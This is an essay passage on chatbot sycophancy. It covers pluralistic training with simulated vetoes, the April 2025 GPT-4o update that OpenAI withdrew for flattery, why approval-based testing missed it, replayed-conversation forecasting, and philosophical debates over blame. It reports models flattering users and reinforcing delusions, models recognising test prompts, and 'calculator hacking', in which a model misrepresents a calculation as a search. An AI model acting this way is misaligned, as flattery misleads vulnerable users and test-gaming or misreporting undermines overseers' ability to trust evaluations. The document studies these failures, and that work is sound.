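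A majority can also be wrong. Conitzer and colleagues argue that feedback from diverse people should give more accurate answers to factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. This works best when people make different mistakes. If most raters share a misconception, adding more raters only makes the reward model more confident in it.

### Training for several viewpoints

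Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to reduce flattery in personal advice with pluralistic preference optimisation, a method that uses vetoes instead of votes to avoid a "tyranny of the majority". In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, picks the three most relevant people besides the user and writes ten replies, some from these people's points of view.

A fixed copy of the same model vetoes replies on behalf of all three and the user, and training favours the replies it doesn't veto. The researchers repeat the whole process three times.

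On general advice questions, the model's rate of endorsing the user's actions fell from 82.6% to 48.6%, compared with 49.6% for human replies, counting only replies that took an explicit position. Telling the original model to consider other people reduced the rate only to 68.1%. When the researchers kept the ten replies but asked the model which it preferred, without any vetoes, training raised the rate to 88.9%, so the improvement depended on the simulated vetoes.

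The researchers also gave the model both sides of the same conflict in separate conversations. Before training, in 62.9% of cases it told both people they were not at fault. After training, this fell to 26.6%, which is good evidence that the model had become less likely to side with whoever was asking.

This result is much weaker evidence that the model had learned the norms of the people affected, because none of them took part. The model guessed what they would accept, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that its guesses may reflect stereotypes or cultural bias. The endorsement rate also fell with each round of training, from 83.4% after the first to 45.0% after the third, before a final correction step. The researchers had tuned the method on separate questions to match the human rate, so the result partly reflects their choice of target. In the Reddit conflicts, the trained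 model more often blamed users whom the top-rated reply had cleared.

The model also sometimes mistakenly answered statements of harmful intent as if it were one of the people in the story, and described its own hurt feelings. Additional training reduced this from 26.7% of replies to 4.9%.

A veto could protect the ten users without savings if the model included someone like them among the people it simulated. But vetoes don't measure how strongly people object either. If the users with savings vetoed the cautious reply over their small loss, no reply would be acceptable to everyone. When the researchers first applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated people similarly vetoed every reply. This left nothing to train on, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions for that model.

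Other developers could avoid a single default by training separate reward models for different groups or adapting the system to each user. In the example, a chatbot that had data on who had savings could encourage the ninety and caution the ten. The total effect would be plus 90 instead of minus 110.

However, personalisation can reproduce flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated a flattering chatbot highly, and a reward model fitted to one such person's ratings would learn that this person likes agreement. It would also leave out the preferences of anyone who never rates the replies, such as a cousin whose wedding the user is thinking of missing. Halpern and colleagues report that some researchers want limits on personalisation because it could reinforce people's existing views.

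Conitzer and colleagues point out that separate systems for separate groups can also divide people unnecessarily. Systems with different goals may come into conflict. Separate systems are also no solution when everyone has to use the same one, for example because a national government has adopted it.

### Standards suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and between situations. A combined preference may also fail to track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. They propose that developers instead align each system with standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a relevant stake negotiate and agree on those standards.

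Under this proposal, a rater would judge whether a reply meets an agreed standard rather than choose the reply they like. For a careers adviser, one standard might be to ask about savings before encouraging anyone to resign. This would protect the ten users while only slightly inconveniencing the ninety, and nobody would have to quantify gains and losses. The patient who enjoys reassurance about his drinking could still agree that a medical chatbot should warn him.

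Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and give no experiment in which people negotiated standards and a developer trained a model on the result. Roles are also harder to define for a general-purpose chatbot than for a careers adviser. For the chatbot, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, but people who disagree about the wedding may also disagree about whether a good assistant would mention family duty.

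Negotiation therefore doesn't remove the need to combine conflicting opinions. Conitzer and colleagues make the same point about Constitutional AI, where somebody has to decide who contributes to the written principles. The researchers who introduced the method said they had chosen their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a middle course in which raters explain their rankings using a fixed list of principles. The system would learn to score replies on each principle separately and then to combine the scores. This would make the trade-offs easier to inspect, but somebody would still have to write the list.

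Whoever writes a standard also needs the authority to impose it on people who disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic write the documents that describe how their models should behave. A user who dislikes those documents can switch to another product, but a relative affected by the advice that user receives doesn't have that choice. Doctors and lawyers answer to professional bodies that can discipline them, but a general-purpose chatbot may give medical, legal and family advice in a single conversation, and it is unclear which body should set its standards.

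## Why did testing miss the GPT-4o failure, and could it have been foreseen?

Writing a standard for a model doesn't ensure that the model will meet it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days, though it had done well in the company's tests and people who tried it before the launch had seemed to like it.

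### The update and its withdrawal

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025). In a longer account three days later, OpenAI explained that engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's replies.

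Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.8 below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.3. The frank reply still leads by 0.5 after any one change, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

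None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Offline evaluations, which score a model's replies to prepared prompts, generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users also went well. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Expert testers also talked with the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

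OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results because a few testers had a bad feeling about it, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

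In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it also admitted that the decision to launch was wrong. Neither post mentions a bug in how the software recorded or used the ratings, so the case fits the definition of a social failure. The blogger Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to put automated tests and A/B results ahead of the testers' judgment.

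### What employees told reporters

Independent reporting suggests that the testers' warning was more specific than OpenAI's posts imply. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, OpenAI had come to treat how often users returned as an important measure of success.

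Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI says no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both statements can be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results, but by the employees' account the company had a more specific warning than a vague unease.

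The rollback also solved less than it appeared to, because HH was the most conspicuous part of a problem that had started earlier. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them.

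### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Paying customers protested, and the company restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

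Some users were deeply attached to GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, quotes a man who says the model talked him out of suicide. A Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the #Keep4o campaign. The same article reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. We can't weigh the model's benefits against its harms by comparing the campaign's posts with the support group's cases, because people came forward for opposite reasons.

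OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that software developers could still build products on it. The company said it retired the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure is a share of all users, it understates demand, because only paying subscribers had regained access to the model. The Decoder reports another reason: officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

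### Why approval was a poor check

Rewarding a model for users' approval tends to reward it for agreeing with them, and OpenAI used approval both to train GPT-4o and to test it. Besides the thumbs ratings, the company trained updates on millions of users' choices between two replies, according to The Decoder. The A/B test relied on the same kinds of feedback, so any bias towards flattery in users' approval would have affected both the training and the test.

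Take the earlier example in which raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 60% of the time, and training raises a model's agreement with a false belief from 30% to 76%. Now let users compare one reply from the new model with one from the old. In 53% of comparisons, the new model agrees and the old one corrects, and the new model wins 60% of these. In 7%, the roles are reversed and it wins 40%. In the other 40%, both replies are of the same kind and it wins half. Its overall win rate is

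0.53 × 0.6 + 0.07 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.55

The company would see the new version beat the old one 55% to 45%. Adding participants would make this figure more precise, but the company still wouldn't learn that the new version endorses the false belief more than twice as often as the old one.

Release also changes who tests the model and how. Participants in an A/B test mostly judge their own conversations. After the launch, people compared replies in public and asked trick questions, such as whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. The updated model replied that it had potential. The public complaints came from vocal users and don't prove that most people disliked the update. The A/B test may have correctly measured what typical users liked, and OpenAI may have erred only in treating that as evidence that the model was good for them.

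A test that grades single replies can't find harm that develops only over a long conversation or across several. After the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep the safeguards reliable in long conversations and across separate ones, so that a model responds appropriately when someone who has expressed suicidal intent later starts a new chat.

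Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a study in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. A test lasting a few days would not have shown either effect.

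People's uses of a chatbot also change. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year before. Tests designed for an earlier mix of uses will contain few such conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, found that technical topics such as software development dominated use but carried minimal risk of undermining people's beliefs, values or actions. Even a test that accurately reflects average use can therefore consist mostly of low-risk conversations.

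### How many users would a test need?

Some harms are so rare that a small test will probably contain no case at all. If harm strikes each user independently with probability p, the chance that a test with n users contains no case is

P(no case) = (1 − p)^n

If a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, a test with 1,000 users has a 90% chance of including no cases. The company would need to include about 30,000 users in the test to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the harmful version reached all 500 million weekly users, about 50,000 people would be harmed.

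The company could still learn very little from a single case, because some people have a mental health crisis in any week whatever software they use. If 7 users in 10,000 showed signs of crisis with the old version and 8 in 10,000 with the new one, the company should expect 21 and 24 cases among 30,000 users of each version. Chance alone often produces a difference of three. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to test about 1.2 million users in each group.

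Few companies could run a test that large, but OpenAI could have, since 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time was 5 million people. The company has said only that a small number of users took part in the A/B test. A larger test would have helped only if it measured the right thing. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

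### OpenAI's crisis estimates

OpenAI published its first estimates of distress among users that October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table converts these estimates into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and shows how easily a small test would miss such cases.

| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes none |
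|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 50% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 22% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 22% |

Some people belong to more than one group. These figures count people who show signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been unwell anyway, and some may have received useful help. OpenAI gives no comparable estimate from before the April update, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the update increased distress.

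When a condition is rare, even a detector with low error rates can flag mostly people who don't have it. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flag only 1% of the others. Among a million users, 700 have such signs. The detector would find 630 of them but also flag about 10,000 people who don't, so only about 6% of the flagged users would be real cases. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people, and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

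*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring harm, because it examines what happened in a conversation as well as the user's vulnerability. It found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of Claude conversations, and signs that distortion had occurred in 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100. It found distorted actions in 0.018%. These are shares of conversations, whereas OpenAI's figures are shares of weekly users, so comparing them doesn't show which product is safer. At rates this low, a company needs a very large sample to study such events.

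### What had people predicted?

A company can foresee a kind of failure, such as users making a chatbot repeat abuse, without knowing who will do it or when. Microsoft said after Tay that a company can't fully predict misuse without learning from mistakes, but that is true of when a particular failure will happen and what form it will take.

In February 2015, a year before Tay, the website Gawker tricked an automated Coca-Cola campaign on Twitter into posting lines from *Mein Kampf*. After Tay, critics recommended simple precautions. MIT Technology Review cites Azeem Azhar, an AI commentator, who said that Microsoft should have prevented Tay from repeating comments and given it stock replies to words such as "Holocaust". Microsoft could have taken both measures without knowing what 4chan users were planning.

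*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) traces the problem to the nature of software that deals directly with the public and changes its own program in response to its interactions. The paper appeared after Tay failed, so it is weaker evidence than the Coca-Cola episode of what Microsoft could have known. Tay had become the best-known warning by the time BlenderBot 3 and Grok produced antisemitic remarks in 2022 and 2025.

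There were more warnings before the GPT-4o update, and they were more specific. In 2021 a researcher warned about "sycophant models" that pursue human approval above everything else. Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in 2022 with tests that any developer could have adapted. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues linked it to raters' comparisons. In 2024 Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed, with simulated users, that training on thumbs ratings could make a model manipulative.

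OpenAI's employees had also seen people become dependent on a chatbot. In 2020 the company supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Some users said they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from training chatbots to keep people engaged "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

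Such a list is easy to assemble once we know which warnings came true. Researchers have also warned of many failures that have not happened, and a company can't prepare equally for all of them. None of the published warnings identified which update would fail, or predicted that changes that looked harmless separately would produce flattery together.

But different precautions require different amounts of foresight. Knowing that sycophancy is possible and harmful is enough reason for a company to test for it before every launch. The company needs a rough estimate of how often sycophancy occurs to decide how many conversations to examine, and it needs evidence about a particular version to withhold that version. OpenAI knew enough to test for sycophancy, and it had at least some evidence against HH.

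Such a test might not have stopped the launch. If engineers had compared HH only with GG, which was already sycophantic, the difference might have looked tolerable. The managers who set aside the testers' opinion could also have set aside a poor score.

### Keeping decisions reversible

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in their lives that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that prediction could solve this dilemma, so he recommended choosing technologies that remain easy to correct and actively looking for signs of error.

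The dilemma describes the retirement of GPT-4o better than its April update. In April, much of the relevant knowledge was available while the update was still easy to stop, and restoring an older version took about a day. Removing the model altogether took two attempts six months apart, because people had come to depend on it.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, argued in *Technologies of Humility* (2003) that formal methods of prediction encourage overconfidence by leaving out whatever they can't measure. She proposed that decision-makers also ask how they have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how people can learn from experience. She wanted them to involve the public in answering these questions.

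Jasanoff's question about framing fits the GPT-4o case well, because OpenAI treated flattery as a matter of personality, which left it outside the safety tests that could block a launch. Asking who was vulnerable would have shifted attention from the average user to people prone to delusions. OpenAI later took a step in this direction by consulting more than 170 mental health clinicians. But the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases, and consulting them is not the same as consulting the people at risk. Her questions also don't specify what rate of harm should stop a launch, so a company still needs measurements.

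### Forecasting from a small test

A small test contains more information than its count of failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad reply, even if it hasn't yet done so. A prompt that looks safe after one try may fail once in a thousand. The researchers found that the risk of the worst prompts tends to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases:

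−ln(p) = C × n^(−k)

Here p is the chance of a bad reply to the riskiest prompt one should expect among n prompts. C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose p is 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. The left side then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, p will be about 5% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000.

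Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the worst risk among 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts. Underestimates matter most here because they give developers false confidence.

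A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true figure were 0.1% or 10%. That may be precise enough to warn a developer that a problem will appear at scale, but not to estimate how many people it will affect. The researchers also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour. And the method forecasts what a model will write, not whether a person will develop a delusion over many replies.

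### Replaying old conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by using past conversations with users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. AI graders then check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After the launch, the researchers apply the same graders to users' conversations with the new model and compare the results with their forecast.

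OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) examined about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. It also applied the method to earlier releases whose results were already known. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

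Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 recognised about 99% or more of the traditional ones but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations. That is almost the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled as tests.

The method looked less impressive when compared with the simplest alternative, assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was no more accurate on average than this assumption, mainly because many of the rates had barely changed. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate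 was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

This method would have partly suited the April 2025 update. Engineers could have replayed conversations in which users asked for personal advice and compared HH's replies with those of older versions, without asking whether anyone liked them. But they would have had to define sycophancy for the grader or rely on the audit to discover it. The only evidence for the audit is the case of calculator hacking, which the researchers say it would have found before release.

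Replaying one reply at a time also can't show how a user changes over a long conversation, and old conversations don't include new uses of the model. OpenAI estimates that its experiments couldn't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues work at the company whose models they tested, although they registered their main hypotheses in advance. Outsiders can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's private data.

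### Releasing slowly and watching

When a company can't predict a harm, it can still limit how many people are exposed to it. If a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, releasing an update to 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million users would harm about 500 people instead of 50,000. This helps only if the company stops before the full release. OpenAI began with a small group in April 2025, but it was measuring approval, and the results encouraged it to continue. After the rollback, it promised an optional "alpha" phase for interested users to give direct feedback. These volunteers may notice more than ordinary users, but they are unlikely to represent the most vulnerable users.

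Monitoring after release revealed HH's flattery within two days, when users were posting absurd examples. But monitoring did not lead OpenAI to withdraw GG, which remained the default model for months while some people had crises during long conversations with it.

Monitoring for specific signs of distress seems to have worked better. After OpenAI defined these signs and trained GPT-5 to respond differently to them, it estimated that replies falling short of its standards were 65% to 80% less common in real conversations than with the August version. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company used its own definitions of a good reply in both the retraining and the monitoring.

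Outside researchers have also found improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, cites a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 performed substantially better on safety than GPT-4o. It also reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. OpenAI says its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. These results support monitoring and correction as a way to reduce a known harm, but people suffered that harm before OpenAI corrected it.

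### The power to stop a launch

Better measurements protect users only if someone can act on them. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence is a tester's judgement. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built these tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. The tests should help prevent the same failures from recurring, but they could miss a new kind of failure.

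A company that gives testers this power must also accept false alarms, because some updates that feel wrong to an expert will be harmless, and delaying them will deprive users of real improvements. Companies also face commercial pressure to release updates that users like. In the same month that OpenAI published its crisis estimates, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI's accounts from 2025 don't describe any update that users liked but the company withheld because its testers found it sycophantic. Such a case would be the clearest evidence that the new rule works.

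## Is anyone to blame when nobody predicted the harm?

Even a company that lets its testers stop a launch will sometimes release a system that harms people in a way nobody predicted. Some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves blame in such cases, because a system that learns can do things its makers neither chose nor expected. Others reply that we should judge the makers' choice to release an unpredictable system.

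### Four kinds of responsibility

When people call someone responsible for a harm, they may mean that this person caused it, deserves blame for it, owes compensation for it, or had a duty to prevent it. In the example of the carpet retailer, each of these can apply to a different party. A rater who prefers the cheerful advice about bleach helps cause the damage, but she hardly deserves blame if she had one minute to decide and no information about wool. A manager who knew this and set the time limit anyway is more plausibly to blame. The retailer may owe the customer a new carpet even if its own staff did nothing wrong. The developer has a duty to check the advice before anyone follows it, whether or not it ever ruins a carpet.

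According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and so overlook the duties that come with a role. This matters because the four kinds of responsibility need different evidence. A court can order a company to pay without deciding that anyone behaved badly, and a company can have a duty to prevent future harm even if nobody was to blame for past harm.

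Blame is the most demanding of the four. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting in a faulty way. Helen Nissenbaum applied his analysis to computers in 1996, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. With systems that learn from people, it is often clear that the developer helped cause the harm, but harder to say whether failing to predict it was a fault.

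### The argument for a responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be to blame comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. In one of his examples, an elevator adjusts its own settings to suit the traffic in an office tower, and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. In another, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

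1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning while people use it takes this control away from its manufacturer and its operator, because neither can predict what it will do.
3. So nobody deserves blame for what such a machine does as a result of its learning.

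Matthias adds that society can't do without these machines, so there will be more and more harms for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

Most people would accept that blame requires some control, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that a person must be able to foresee the particular event. We don't normally believe this. We blame a drunk driver for hitting a pedestrian because he chose to drive, even though he couldn't foresee which pedestrian he would hit. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its elevators without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. For chatbots it is the main point, because critics of Microsoft and OpenAI object to the companies' decisions to release a system in a certain condition, and a company can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing each instance.

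Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions. Knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given elevator will, so he thinks we can't use the figure to decide who is responsible. That is true for one long wait, but the figure is very useful for judging the decision to sell elevators. Suppose the carpet retailer knows that its assistant gives ruinous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, and it expects 200,000 conversations a year. It can't know which customers will get that advice, but it should expect about 200 such conversations.

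The premise that learning removes control holds much more strongly for some systems than for others, and Matthias himself describes a gradual decline in control. The programmer of an ordinary program writes every instruction and can find the faulty one. A neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, so its maker can only try inputs and observe the results. If the network also learns while in use, even these tests go out of date, and the machine has to make errors to improve. Most chatbots don't learn while in use, because their weights stay fixed between updates. Their developers can test an update, hold it back or restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Tay might have been a better example for Matthias, but how much it learned from its users is unknown.

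Makers also control what kinds of error a system tends to make. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but more likely to raise false alarms. They couldn't predict which healthy patients would receive a frightening diagnosis, but they chose to accept such mistakes and could explain why. A developer that rewards a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings makes a similar choice when it decides how much weight to give approval relative to accuracy.

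Even where the makers do lack control, the absence of blame may not create a responsibility gap. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. People accept many accidents this way. To show that learning machines create a special problem, Matthias would need cases where blame seems appropriate but nobody qualifies for it.

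His claim that society can't do without such machines is also weaker for chatbots than for his own examples, which include planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. Microsoft could have done without an entertainment product that learned from strangers on Twitter, or released one that didn't learn from them.

### Many hands

Blame can also be hard to place when people controlled every decision, because so many of them were involved. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. Cooper and colleagues summarise four levels at which she found it. In a company, no one person makes all the decisions about a product. Separate teams write its parts, often using software from elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs that may be unreliable. When a machine fails, the cause may lie in the code, the hardware or the connection between them.

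Machine learning increases the number of people involved. One group defines the task and collects the data, another selects the type of model, and others train many versions, choose the one that scores best and monitor it after release. RLHF adds the raters and the people who wrote their instructions. Many companies also start from a model that someone else trained for general use. If that model causes harm in a particular setting, its creator may have failed to state its limits, or the company may have ignored them.

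The GPT-4o update shows how this can happen inside one company. The update combined multiple changes, and an engineer responsible for one of them could truthfully say that it had looked beneficial by itself. But someone also decided to launch the combined model despite the expert testers' doubts. With so many contributors, it is hard to say who caused the flattery, but much easier to say who approved the release. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address, rather than a limit on what anyone can know. Companies can make this tracing easier by recording who decided what and on what evidence.

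Nissenbaum also warned that developers escape blame by describing errors as inevitable. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning than for ordinary software, because even a good model makes some mistakes. If a program for detecting skin cancer has an expected accuracy of 94%, its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. However, Cooper and colleagues point out that what counts as inevitable changes as tools improve. For example, a developer could reasonably have missed sycophancy before researchers published tests for it in 2022, but had a weaker excuse afterward if it didn't use one.

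Blaming the machine doesn't solve the problem either. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death, but it has no intentions.

### Blaming the nearest human

When responsibility is hard to trace, the public may blame whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology.

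One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators misread the situation and switched off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the control room didn't directly display the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident. The operators made serious mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes much more likely.

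Elish sees the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian. The car's software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. The media soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down and faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote. Aviation research had already found that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine that usually works without them.

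Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. Her cases show how misplaced blame arises, but they can't show how common it is, because she selected them to illustrate the idea.

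In experiments reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge imagined cases in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. This supports Elish's concern about shared control, but the participants read short descriptions of car crashes, and people may judge a chatbot's failure differently.

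When a system learns from feedback, its paid raters could easily be blamed unfairly. A developer could attribute a bad model to careless raters, even though the developer chose their deadlines, pay and instructions. A user who acts on flattering advice could also be blamed for not checking it, but Chandra and colleagues' simulation suggests that even a perfect reasoner can become certain of something false while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. It would be less unfair to blame the people who attacked Tay, because they had full control over what they typed.

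### Judging the decision to release

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky reject the excuse that nobody could have predicted Tay's behaviour. They adapt the legal proverb that ignorance of the law is no excuse, arguing that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse" and that whoever releases a program remains responsible for it. Microsoft may not have expected that particular attack, but it should have expected that Tay, as learning software, might do something unexpected.

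This reverses Matthias's argument. He takes unpredictability as a reason not to blame the makers, and Wolf and colleagues take it as a reason for them to be more careful before release. They don't place the whole burden on developers, however. In earlier work they had argued that buyers, trainers and anyone who deploys such a system share the duty to avoid harm. They make four demands of people who develop software that learns from the public:

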